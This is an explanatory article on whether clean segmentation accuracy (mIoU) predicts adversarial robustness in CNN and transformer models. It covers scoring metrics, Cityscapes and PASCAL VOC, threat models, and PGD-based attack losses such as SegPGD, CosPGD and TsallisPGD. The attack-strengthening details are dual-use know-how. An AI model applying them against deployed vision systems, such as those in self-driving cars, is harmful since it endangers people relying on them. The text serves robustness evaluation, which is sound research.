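# Does clean segmentation accuracy predict adversarial vulnerability in CNN and transformer models?

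## Segmentation models, clean accuracy and adversarial perturbations

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image. In a photograph of a street, the labels might include road, car, person and sky. Self-driving cars and medical imaging are common applications. An image classifier returns one label for the whole image, while a segmentation model returns about two million for a street image of 2048 by 1024 pixels.

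Researchers usually rank segmentation models by their accuracy on unaltered images. They have also known since 2013 that a deliberately computed, imperceptible change to an image can make a neural network's output badly wrong. An engineer who picks the top-ranked model would like to know whether it also outperforms the others on images altered this way. The models come in two main families, convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and the newer transformers, and the answer may differ between them.

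### Intersection over union

The usual score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. To compute it for one class, say person, one collects the pixels that the model labels as person and the pixels that really show a person. The intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. With TP for pixels that the model correctly gives the class, FP for pixels that it wrongly gives the class, and FN for pixels of the class that it misses:

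IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The mIoU is the plain average over all classes. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) add up the three counts over the whole test set before dividing, so the score is not an average over images. They exclude pixels that annotators marked as void.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, seven of road and three of a person. A model labels all seven road pixels and one person pixel correctly, but labels the other two person pixels as road.

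| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Person | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

The mIoU is (0.78 + 0.33) / 2, or about 56%, although 80% of the pixels are right, because the person class counts for half the score but covers less than a third of the picture. If an attacker flips the last correctly labelled person pixel to road, pixel accuracy falls only to 70%, but mIoU falls to 35%. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, make the same point about indoor scenes, where walls and floors fill so much of the image that pixel accuracy mostly reflects those few classes.

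Clean mIoU is the score on unaltered test images, and robust mIoU is the score on the same images after a stated attack.

### Cityscapes, ADE20K and PASCAL VOC

Most of the evidence on street scenes comes from Cityscapes. Cordts and colleagues filmed it from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, between spring and fall, and avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined the objects in 5,000 images, spending more than an hour and a half on each. Cordts and colleagues split these images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, with no city in more than one set. The annotators used 30 classes, but the benchmark scores only 19 because the others are too rare.

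The organisers withhold the test labels, so robustness studies tend to use the 500 validation images. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr) uses them at half their original width and height because some models would otherwise have needed too much memory. A model's clean mIoU in an attack study may therefore differ from its leaderboard figure.

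A control experiment by Cordts and colleagues helps interpret low scores. They gave each pixel position its most frequent label in the training set, and this fixed map reached roughly 10% mIoU. A model that scores 4% under attack is therefore doing worse than a map that ignores the test image.

ADE20K has 20,210 training, 2,000 validation and 3,000 test images of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes, and its benchmark scores models on 150 classes. PASCAL VOC 2012 has 20 object classes plus background, with 1,464 training, 1,449 validation and 1,456 test images, all labelled. Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017) tested DeepLabV3 on this dataset in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*.

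### From image to label map

A segmentation model typically has a backbone and a decoder. The backbone turns the image into a grid of features, which are lists of numbers that describe what each part of the image contains. The decoder turns these features into labels.

A CNN's basic operation slides a small filter, often three by three, across the image, and each output value depends only on the inputs under the filter. As layers stack up, a unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, grows, and in theory it grows quickly. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016) note in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* that the theoretical receptive field of ResNet, a standard CNN backbone, exceeds the input image, but that the region with real influence is much smaller. In their example, a plain CNN labels a boat on a river as a car, an error that knowledge of the wider scene would have prevented.

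Their model, PSPNet, captures that wider scene by averaging features. The backbone produces a feature map at one eighth of the image's width and height. The network averages this map over its whole area and over the cells of 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6 grids, resizes the averages to match the map, and attaches them to the original features. A final convolution predicts the labels from the combined features.

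DeepLabV3 widens the filter instead. It uses atrous (or dilated) convolution, which leaves gaps between the filter's weights. For an input x, a filter w and a rate r, the output at position i is

y[i] = Σₖ x[i + r·k] · w[k]

At r = 1 this is ordinary convolution. At r = 6 a three-by-three filter spans 13 by 13 positions but still has only nine weights. DeepLabV3 runs filters at rates 6, 12 and 18 in parallel, together with a one-by-one filter. At very large rates the outer weights land beyond the edge of the feature map and only the centre one has any effect, so Chen and colleagues also add an average over the whole image.

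Transformers treat distance differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turned each patch into a vector. In a step called self-attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value from every patch. It compares each patch's query with the keys of all patches, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

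Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the length of the key vectors. Two patches at opposite corners can exchange information in the first layer as easily as neighbours can. But the network must learn nearly all spatial relations from data, whereas every layer of a CNN has locality built in. When trained on mid-sized datasets, the Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below comparable ResNets; it matched or overtook them after training on 14 to 300 million images. This matters when comparing models under attack, because a transformer and a CNN in the same table may differ in training data as well as design.

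Patches 16 pixels wide are coarse for segmentation. SegFormer (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses patches of 4 by 4 pixels. The paper's 1024 by 1024 Cityscapes crops each contain 65,536 of these patches, so full attention would compare more than four billion pairs. SegFormer reduces this by shortening the list of keys and values by a factor of 64 in the first stage and by 16, 4 and 1 in the later stages. It also merges patches between stages, which produces features at 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's resolution. A light decoder made of linear layers brings these features to one size, joins them and predicts the labels.

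Xie and colleagues also measured which part of the image influences a prediction, averaged over 100 Cityscapes images. In DeepLabV3+, a successor of DeepLabV3, that region stayed relatively small even in the deepest stage. SegFormer's early stages were local, much like convolutions, and its last stage drew on distant parts of the image. However, PSPNet and DeepLabV3 both feed an average over the whole image into every prediction, so a disturbance in one corner can reach any label in these CNNs too. The measurements therefore don't establish that disturbances travel further in transformers than in CNNs generally.

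Many segmentation models combine convolutions and transformers. SegFormer has three-by-three convolutions inside its transformer blocks, so it doesn't need explicit position codes. SETR, an earlier model, puts a convolutional decoder on a Vision Transformer. *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021) presents Mask2Former, in which a backbone extracts features, a pixel decoder raises their resolution, and a transformer decoder then works with a fixed set of learned vectors called queries, 100 by default. Each query produces one mask and its class label, and attends only to the area of the mask that the previous layer predicted. The model then combines the masks into a label map. The backbone can be a ResNet or a Swin Transformer.

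Researchers commonly classify segmentation models by backbone, as in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark with 76 segmentation models. Under this convention, a Mask2Former with a ResNet backbone counts as a CNN even though its decoder is a transformer.

### Perturbations and budgets

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f answer l:

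minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with x + r still a valid image

For every network and sample studied, a change that was hard to see could fool the network. A good share of the altered images also fooled networks with different settings or entirely separate training data.

Adversarial attacks extend easily to segmentation because segmentation networks are trained on an error term at each pixel, and an attacker can manipulate all of these terms at once. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) showed on Cityscapes that an attacker can easily make a network mislabel whole regions, replacing the correct labels with ones that suit the attacker.

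Most later work turns the problem around. It fixes how large the change δ may be and looks for the one that does the most damage. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and researchers measure it in two main ways:

- Under an ℓ∞ budget, no single colour value may change by more than ε: maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε.
- Under an ℓ2 budget, the change has a limited length over the whole image: √(Σᵢ δᵢ²) ≤ ε. The attacker may spread it thinly or concentrate it on a few pixels.

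A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which allows each red, green or blue value to change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Arnab and colleagues write this budget as 8, and they tested values from 0.25 to 32. The change is conspicuous at 32, but at 0.25 it usually disappears when the values are rounded to whole numbers. Even at 0.25, every model they analysed lost at least 9% of its IoU.

How the two budgets compare depends on image size. If each of n colour values moves by ε, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is ε√n. With ε = 8/255, this is about 12 for a 224 by 224 colour image, a common size in image classification, and about 79 for a full Cityscapes frame. The same ℓ2 budget is therefore much tighter on a larger image, and an ℓ2 figure is hard to interpret without the resolution.

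### What the attacker knows and may touch

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by their knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel to increase the error. Few real attackers have this access, but white-box tests are meant to find the worst case.

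In a transfer attack, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes it, the attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose parameters are available, and applies it to a target model without querying the target. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) reports an early case, in which one fixed pattern, computed on a fully convolutional network (FCN) and added to Cityscapes images, cut the IoU of a PSPNet from 75.8% to 8.8%.

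In a query attack, the attacker submits images to the target model and adjusts them based on its outputs. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence values, while decision-based attacks use only its final labels. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. *SegPAR* (2026) describes a decision-based attack on segmentation models that alters only a small number of pixels. The attack sharply reduced the IoU of traffic signs, traffic lights, persons and riders within about 200 queries.

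A localized attack alters only one region of the image, as a sticker or poster in the scene would, often with no limit on how much the pixels there change. The attacker may have any level of knowledge about the model. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) computed a single patch from 100 Cityscapes images and placed it at a fixed position in 400 others. The patch caused wrong labels over a large area far from it. Networks that use the wider scene to recognise an object, such as a boat, also allow a patch to affect predictions elsewhere in the image.

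### Three versions of the question

Whether clean mIoU "predicts" robustness can mean at least three things.

The claim that clean accuracy predicts vulnerability can mean that a model with a high clean mIoU is guaranteed to keep an acceptable score under attack. The PSPNet that fell from 75.8% to 8.8% is a counterexample that refutes this.

Prediction can also mean that the models that rank higher on clean images still rank higher under attack, even if every model loses a great deal of accuracy. A rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. On PASCAL VOC, Arnab and colleagues found that models ranked about the same by robustness as by clean accuracy. The exception was at the top, where PSPNet had the best clean score but a version of DeepLab v2 beat it under attack at every perturbation budget they tried.

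Vulnerability can also be measured by the retention ratio, the share of accuracy that a model keeps under attack (robust mIoU divided by clean mIoU). Clean mIoU can predict how models rank on robust mIoU without predicting this ratio. If every model lost exactly half its score, clean mIoU would rank the models perfectly under attack, but they would all be equally fragile. If one model fell from 80% to 40% and another from 70% to 38%, the first would still have the higher robust mIoU, but it would have kept 50% of its accuracy and the second 54%.

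*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) shows that adversarial vulnerability can vary widely between architectures. On clean Cityscapes images, DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-101 backbone scored 80.20%, SETR 78.10% and SegFormer 76.54%. A standard gradient attack computed on an FCN reduced these scores to 8.09%, 42.09% and 33.96%, respectively. DeepLabV3, which had the highest clean score, kept about a tenth of its accuracy, while SETR kept more than half. However, the FCN is also a CNN, and perturbations may transfer more easily between similar models, so part of the gap could reflect DeepLabV3's similarity to the FCN rather than a general weakness.

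## How robustness is scored, and how the score shapes the answer

DeepLabV3 comes last in that transfer test by any measure of robustness. Most comparisons are closer, so the choice of measure can decide which model looks more robust.

### Robust mIoU, the drop and the retention ratio

Robust mIoU follows the usual formula, with all pixel counts taken from the attacked images. Two other common scores compare it with the clean figure:

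- absolute drop = clean mIoU − robust mIoU
- retention ratio q = robust mIoU / clean mIoU

Arnab and colleagues adapted the ratio from work on image classification because their models had different clean accuracies. In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues call the ratio Q and plot it against the perturbation budget for ICNet, a lightweight CNN. The ratio is still in use. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) averages a model's mIoU over many kinds and strengths of image corruption on Cityscapes and divides the result by the clean mIoU.

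In the earlier example, model A fell from 80% to 40% and model B fell from 70% to 38%.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mIoU | 80% | 70% | A |
| Robust mIoU | 40% | 38% | A |
| Absolute drop | 40 points | 32 points | B |
| Retention ratio | 0.50 | 0.54 | B |

An engineer choosing which model to deploy should prefer A, which is more accurate both with and without the attack. A researcher who wants to know which design resists the attack better has some reason to study B. B would have to keep 57% of its clean score to match A under attack.

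Either relative score can be misleading on its own. The fixed label map scores 10% mIoU on Cityscapes, but because it does not depend on the test image, it has a perfect retention ratio of 1 and a drop of zero.

### Corruption error

Research on noise, blur and weather has its own pair of scores, which differ in the same way. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image classifiers on 15 corruptions at five severities each. They divided a classifier's error by that of AlexNet, an early CNN, so that hard corruptions wouldn't dominate the average. With Eₛ for the error at severity s and E₀ for the error on clean images, the scores for a classifier f are

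corruption error = Σₛ Eₛ(f) / Σₛ Eₛ(AlexNet)

relative corruption error = Σₛ [Eₛ(f) − E₀(f)] / Σₛ [Eₛ(AlexNet) − E₀(AlexNet)]

Lower is better for both mean corruption error and the relative score. From AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and mean corruption error fell from 100 to 76.7. The relative score barely changed and, if anything, got slightly worse. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because it made fewer mistakes in general.

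Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, adapted both formulas to segmentation by replacing the error with 1 − mIoU. The relative score is then one model's absolute drop in mIoU divided by another's. On Cityscapes images with added fog, PSPNet fell from 78.8% to 34.4%, and ICNet, their reference model, fell from 65.9% to 27.3%. PSPNet has the higher mIoU in fog, which gives it a corruption score of 90% of ICNet's. But it lost 44.4 points against ICNet's 38.6, which gives it a relative score of 115%. PSPNet also has the higher retention ratio, at 0.44 against 0.41. The drop and the ratio can therefore rank the same two models differently, even though both correct for clean accuracy.

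### Why weak attacks make the scores agree

Rearranging the definition of the retention ratio gives

robust mIoU = clean mIoU × q

Clean mIoU is thus a factor of the score it is meant to predict. If an attack is so weak that every model keeps between 97% and 99% of its accuracy, a model that scores 80% on clean images drops to about 78% and one that scores 70% drops to about 69%, regardless of which one resists better. The rank correlation is high, but the attacked scores mostly repeat the clean ranking.

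Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the size of the effect is then easy to work out. Let s be the standard deviation of log clean mIoU across the models, and t that of log q. If q has nothing to do with clean accuracy, the correlation between log clean mIoU and log robust mIoU is

ρ = s / √(s² + t²)

Suppose clean accuracy is unrelated to resistance, and clean scores vary by about 5% from model to model (s = 0.05). If the attack is weak and the ratios vary by only 1% (t = 0.01), the correlation is 0.98. If the attack is stronger and the ratios vary by 20%, the correlation is 0.24.

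The same arithmetic applies to corruptions, as Kamann and Rother's Cityscapes table of 12 CNNs shows. Under a mild blur that imitates lens aberrations, the models kept 89% to 99% of their clean mIoU, and the rank correlation between clean and blurred scores works out at 0.96. Under Gaussian noise, the correlation with clean scores is about 0.10. GSCNN scored highest on clean images (80.9%) and under the mild blur, but lowest under the noise (5.5%). The low correlation for noise also needs some caution, because all 12 models scored between 5.5% and 17%, so close to the bottom of the scale that small differences decide their order.

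Correlating clean mIoU with the retention ratio avoids this problem but can create the opposite one. Suppose an attack reduces every model to about 4% mIoU. A model that started at 80% has kept 5% of its mIoU, and one that started at 60% has kept 6.7%, so the better clean model looks more fragile even though both ended at the same level. The ratio is informative only when mIoU under attack stays well above this floor.

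This coupling affects how strongly some published findings count as evidence. Arnab and colleagues found that models on PASCAL VOC rank about the same by robustness as by clean accuracy. They measured robustness with the ratio, so the shared factor can't explain this result. Most of their networks also had similar clean scores, so the ratio and the robust IoU must rank those networks nearly alike.

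The choice of score is more likely to have affected Kamann and Rother's conclusion. They report that robustness mostly rises with clean performance in segmentation, in contrast to image classification. But they rely mainly on the plain corruption score, which includes clean accuracy, while the finding that classifiers' robustness changed little is based on the relative score. The classifiers also improved on the plain score, so at least part of the contrast may come from the choice of score.

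### Attack success and the worst of several attacks

Attack papers often report how well the attack worked instead of how well the model held up. For a classifier, success is a yes or no: the label is wrong or it isn't. In segmentation an attack may flip 60% of the pixels, or all but a handful. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) therefore defines an attack pixel success rate for each image:

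success rate = (pixels with a wrong label under attack) / (all pixels that count)

The paper treats an attack as successful when this rate reaches 99%. If every labelled pixel counts, the rate is one minus the pixel accuracy under attack, so a model that mislabels 7% of pixels on clean images has a success rate of 7% before anyone attacks it.

Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label need a different metric. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) measures the percentage of pixels in a chosen region that take on the attacker's label. If the region is small, this percentage can be high while mIoU barely changes.

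Any single attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack might have done more damage. Testers therefore run several and keep the worst result. For pixel accuracy, they choose the attack that leaves the fewest correct pixels in each image, then average over images. Pooled mIoU can't be minimized separately for each image, because changing the attack on one image changes the numerator and denominator totals for whole classes. The most harmful attack on one image therefore depends on the attacks chosen for all the others. With three attacks and 500 images, there are 3⁵⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check.

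Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, use a greedy search to approximate the lowest mIoU that can be reached by choosing one attack for each image. They start with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the test set. They then go through the images in random order, switch an image to another attack whenever this lowers the overall mIoU, and repeat until no switch helps, which typically takes five to ten rounds.

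Combining attacks can give a considerably lower robustness score than running any one of them alone. For one PASCAL VOC model at a perturbation budget of 8/255, three attacks run separately reduced mIoU to 41.3%, 40.6% and 38.4%, while the combination reduced it to 34.6%. The attack that lowered mIoU the most lowered pixel accuracy the least, to 77.4% compared with about 74% for the other two, because it concentrated on rare classes.

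*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* follows a simpler convention and reports the lowest whole-dataset mIoU among the attacks, which would be 38.4% in the example above. "Worst case" can therefore refer to different measures in different papers.

### Large roads and small pedestrians

A few large classes dominate pixel accuracy in street scenes, as they do in indoor ones. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) reports 1.5 billion pixels of drivable road and 13 million pixels of persons in a set of street images, a ratio of about 115 to 1. In the PASCAL VOC validation set, 74% of pixels are background, so a model that labelled everything as background would have a pixel accuracy of 74% and an mIoU of about 3.5%.

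Croce and colleagues show that mIoU's equal weighting of classes gives more weight to individual pixels of rarer classes. Since TP / (TP + FP + FN) can't exceed TP / (TP + FN), mIoU is at most the average of the per-class accuracies. In that average, a correct pixel's weight is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of pixels of its class in the dataset. One person pixel in the street images above would count as much as about 115 road pixels.

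*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* criticises mIoU as biased towards small regions, while Cordts and colleagues call it biased towards large objects. Both are right. Compared with pixel accuracy, mIoU gives more weight to classes that cover few pixels. Within a class, however, it is usually computed by pooling the pixels of all images, so a nearby pedestrian counts for far more than a distant one. In *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) describe a Cityscapes car whose side mirror alone covers about 2,000 pixels, twice as many as another entire car further away.

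Averaging image by image reduces this bias. Let i run over the N images and k over the K classes, and let Kᵢ be the number of classes really present in image i. Then

pooled mIoU = (1/K) Σₖ [ Σᵢ TPᵢₖ / Σᵢ (TPᵢₖ + FPᵢₖ + FNᵢₖ) ]

image-wise mIoU = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Kᵢ) Σₖ TPᵢₖ / (TPᵢₖ + FPᵢₖ + FNᵢₖ)

where the inner sum of the second formula covers only the classes present in that image. This is the convention of Wang and colleagues. Other papers may treat absent classes differently, which makes image-wise scores hard to compare between papers.

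Suppose a model correctly labels every pixel in two street images. Each image has 100,000 pixels and shows only road and one pedestrian. The pedestrian covers 10,000 pixels in the first image and, being farther away, 500 in the second. An attack then makes the model label the distant pedestrian as road, while all other labels stay the same.

| Score | Value under attack | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
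| Pixel accuracy | 99.75% | 199,500 of 200,000 pixels are right |
| Pooled mIoU | 97.5% | road 99.7%, person 10,000/10,500 = 95.2% |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.9% | first image 100%, second image 49.75% |
| Pedestrians found | 50% | one of two |

The model now misses half of the pedestrians, but the two most common scores have barely changed. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) found that some models trained to resist attacks seem to preserve large objects but miss small ones. They therefore recommend reporting the image-wise score alongside the two common ones.

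Image-wise averaging would still miss the loss if both pedestrians stood in the same image, because the nearby one would again outweigh the other and the image would score 97.3%. Measuring the loss requires a score that separates individual objects. Cordts and colleagues proposed one for Cityscapes. It weights each true-positive and false-negative pixel by the average object size in its class divided by the size of its own object. Here the average is 5,250 pixels, so each pixel of the distant pedestrian counts 10.5 times and each pixel of the near one counts 0.525 times. Each pedestrian then contributes 5,250, and the person class scores 50%.

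Image resolution has a similar effect. When Cordts and colleagues shrank the correct label maps to half size and enlarged them again, ordinary IoU hardly changed, but the object-weighted version clearly fell. Attack studies that use half-size Cityscapes images, such as the one by Arnab and colleagues, may therefore lose detail on small objects with hardly any change in pooled mIoU.

Bär and colleagues computed perturbations that made ICNet erase only the pedestrians, replacing each with the nearest other class. The perturbations stayed within a budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. In their example, the other classes remained intact, so the label map looked like a plausible empty street.

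### Matching the score to the question

Testing whether a high clean mIoU guarantees acceptable performance under attack requires comparing robust mIoU under the worst available combination of attacks with a threshold that the tester sets beforehand. A retention ratio can't answer this question because it doesn't show the absolute score, and a model that retains 60% of a poor clean mIoU still performs poorly under attack.

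The rank correlation between clean and robust mIoU is the natural measure of whether the best clean models remain the best under attack. A reader also needs to know how much the retention ratios vary, since a high correlation means little if every model kept nearly all of its accuracy. The retention ratio itself measures whether accurate models lose a smaller share of their accuracy, preferably when compared among models with similar clean scores.

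None of these scores is enough for a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Absolute scores matter more than relative ones here, because the danger depends on what the model misses under attack, however accurate it was on clean images. Even robust mIoU is only a rough guide, because it doesn't separate missed objects from false alarms.

*MetaFusion* (2019) shows how much the choice of score can matter on unaltered Cityscapes images. It compares the standard decision rule, which gives each pixel its most probable class, with a rule that corrects for how common each class is and so favours rare ones. With one CNN, the alternative rule cut missed person segments from 839 to 476, but it raised false detections from 865 to 4,885 and lowered mean IoU by 8.4%. The alternative is worse by mean IoU, but whether it is also less safe depends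 on how one weighs missed pedestrians against unnecessary braking.

For street scenes, the most useful evidence would be separate per-object counts of missed and falsely detected people under the strongest attacks available. Averages can also hide a few images where segmentation fails badly, so Wang and colleagues sort the images by IoU for each class and average only the lowest few per cent.

The choice of score can affect comparisons between CNNs and transformers even without an attack. Among the 15 networks that Wang and colleagues trained, one with ConvNeXt, a convolutional backbone, usually had the best scores, perhaps because it was pretrained on a larger dataset. Two networks with SegFormer's transformer backbone did better on many of the worst-case scores.

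However, a cut-off that keeps too few images can give every model the same score. On PASCAL Context, another dataset of everyday scenes, the networks' average image-level scores ranged from 46.00% to 60.17%, but all of them scored 0% on the worst 1% of images for each class. An attack can't lower that score any further, so a robustness test would need to include a larger share of the images to tell the models apart.

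## How attacks on segmentation work, and how weak attacks mislead

A robust mIoU is close to the true worst case only if the attack has searched well. Most white-box attacks on segmentation models search with projected gradient descent (PGD) and differ mainly in the loss they try to increase. The choice of loss can change a single model's measured robustness several times over.

### Projected gradient descent

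Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. PGD leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, write one step as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps, y holds the correct labels, L is the loss and α is the step size. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a step goes as follows:

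1. The attacker runs the model on the current image and computes the loss.
2. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Each colour value moves by α in that direction. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so all values move equally far.
4. The projection Π pulls back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the valid range.

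PGD starts from a random point within the budget. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes the same steps but starts from the unaltered image.

The step size and the number of steps determine how much of the budget an attack can use. With the usual budget ε of 8/255, or about 0.031, and a step size α of 0.01, a colour value needs four steps to reach the edge of the budget. Two steps of BIM can move it by at most 0.02, or about 5/255, so a two-step attack "at 8/255" never reaches its stated limit. If the step size is larger than the budget, each step jumps across most of the permitted range, and the attack cannot make fine adjustments.

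### Why pixels that are already wrong get in the way

Croce and colleagues note that an attack on a segmentation model has to change the predicted labels of 100,000 pixels or more with a single perturbation, while an attack on a classifier has to change only one label. Adjusting the perturbation so that the model mislabels the road may restore the correct label on the pavement.

The obvious loss for PGD is the one used in training, the cross-entropy summed over all pixels:

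L = Σᵢ ℓᵢ, with ℓᵢ = −log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of pixel i. This loss has no upper limit. An attack can keep increasing it by making wrong pixels more confidently wrong, which does nothing to mIoU.

The gradient makes matters worse. Let g be the length of the gradient of one pixel's cross-entropy with respect to the model's K class scores. Croce and colleagues prove that

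K/(K−1) · (1−p)² ≤ g² ≤ (1−p)² + (1−p)

Both bounds grow as p falls. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, g is between 0.10 and 0.33 for a pixel that the model labels correctly with p = 0.9, and between 1.02 and 1.40 for a pixel that the attack has already flipped, with p = 0.01. The flipped pixel therefore has at least three times as much weight at this stage of the calculation, although the effect on the image also depends on how strongly each pixel's scores respond to the colour values.

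*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) shows the consequence on PASCAL VOC, where DeepLabV3 still had an mIoU of 6.79% after 100 steps of PGD with this loss. In one of the paper's example images, PGD made the model label most of the picture as a class that was present in it, and the region that belonged to that class kept its correct label.

Slow attacks of this kind have misled researchers before. According to Matyasko and colleagues, early studies that borrowed PGD from classification led to the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

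### Giving pixels different weights

*SegPGD* (2022) introduced an attack of the same name that divides the pixels at every step. With C for the pixels that the model still labels correctly and W for those it labels wrongly, the loss at step t of T is

L = (1 − λ) · Σ_{i∈C} ℓᵢ + λ · Σ_{i∈W} ℓᵢ, with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

λ is zero at the first step, so only correctly classified pixels count. It then rises to almost one half, by which point the two groups count almost equally. If misclassified pixels never counted, later steps could restore their correct labels.

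Agnihotri and colleagues object to the sharp division. Two pixels on either side of the decision boundary may have almost the same probabilities, yet SegPGD at first gives one of them full weight and the other none. As pixels cross the boundary, the direction of the gradient can swing back and forth. Their attack, CosPGD, uses a continuous weight instead, the cosine similarity between the model's vector of class probabilities Pᵢ and a label vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

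L = Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓᵢ, with wᵢ = pᵢ / ‖Pᵢ‖₂

The weight is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one. Over 100 steps on DeepLabV3, the gradient changed direction less often under CosPGD than under PGD or SegPGD. The model that had scored 6.79% under PGD scored 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0% under CosPGD.

Croce and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first, masked cross-entropy, drops each pixel from the loss while it is misclassified. The second replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This divergence has an upper limit, and its gradient fades to zero as p approaches zero, so confidently misclassified pixels lose their influence without a mask.

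TsallisPGD, published in May 2026, makes the weighting adjustable. Matyasko and colleagues use a family of losses with a parameter q:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

The derivative of the new loss is −p^(−q), or p^(1−q) · (−1/p). Since −1/p is the derivative of ordinary cross-entropy, the new loss multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q). At q = 1 this factor is 1 and the attack is plain PGD. Lower values of q shift the emphasis to pixels that the model labels correctly and confidently. By the paper's estimate, the gradient is largest at p = (1−q)/(2−q), which is 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0.

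No fixed q worked best for every dataset, model and budget. TsallisPGD therefore raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it starts with the pixels that are hardest to flip and ends with ordinary cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule from six candidates on separate validation images and then used it unchanged.

The formulas give the following factors for three pixels, each with all its remaining probability on one wrong class. The factor multiplies the loss for SegPGD, CosPGD and the mask, and the cross-entropy gradient for the other methods. Only the ratios within a row matter, because PGD uses only the sign of the final gradient.

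| Method | Correct, p = 0.9 | Just wrong, p = 0.4 | Clearly wrong, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SegPGD, first step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, last step | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| CosPGD | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| TsallisPGD, q = −2 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.000001 |
| TsallisPGD, q = 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

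Matyasko and colleagues compared the six losses using 300 steps for each and the same rule for setting the step size. The figures below are mIoU, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The PSPNet had ordinary training. The other model, UPerNet with a convolutional ConvNeXt backbone, withstands much larger budgets because it had adversarial training.

| Loss | PSPNet, Cityscapes, ε = 0.25/255 | UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, ε = 4/255 | UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, ε = 12/255 |
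|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.6% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Plain cross-entropy | 12.9% | 65.5% | 23.2% |
| SegPGD | 9.2% | 64.7% | 11.6% |
| CosPGD | 5.8% | 65.0% | 12.6% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 6.5% | 64.8% | 15.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 5.0% | 65.8% | 10.1% |
| TsallisPGD | 5.6% | 64.7% | 9.7% |

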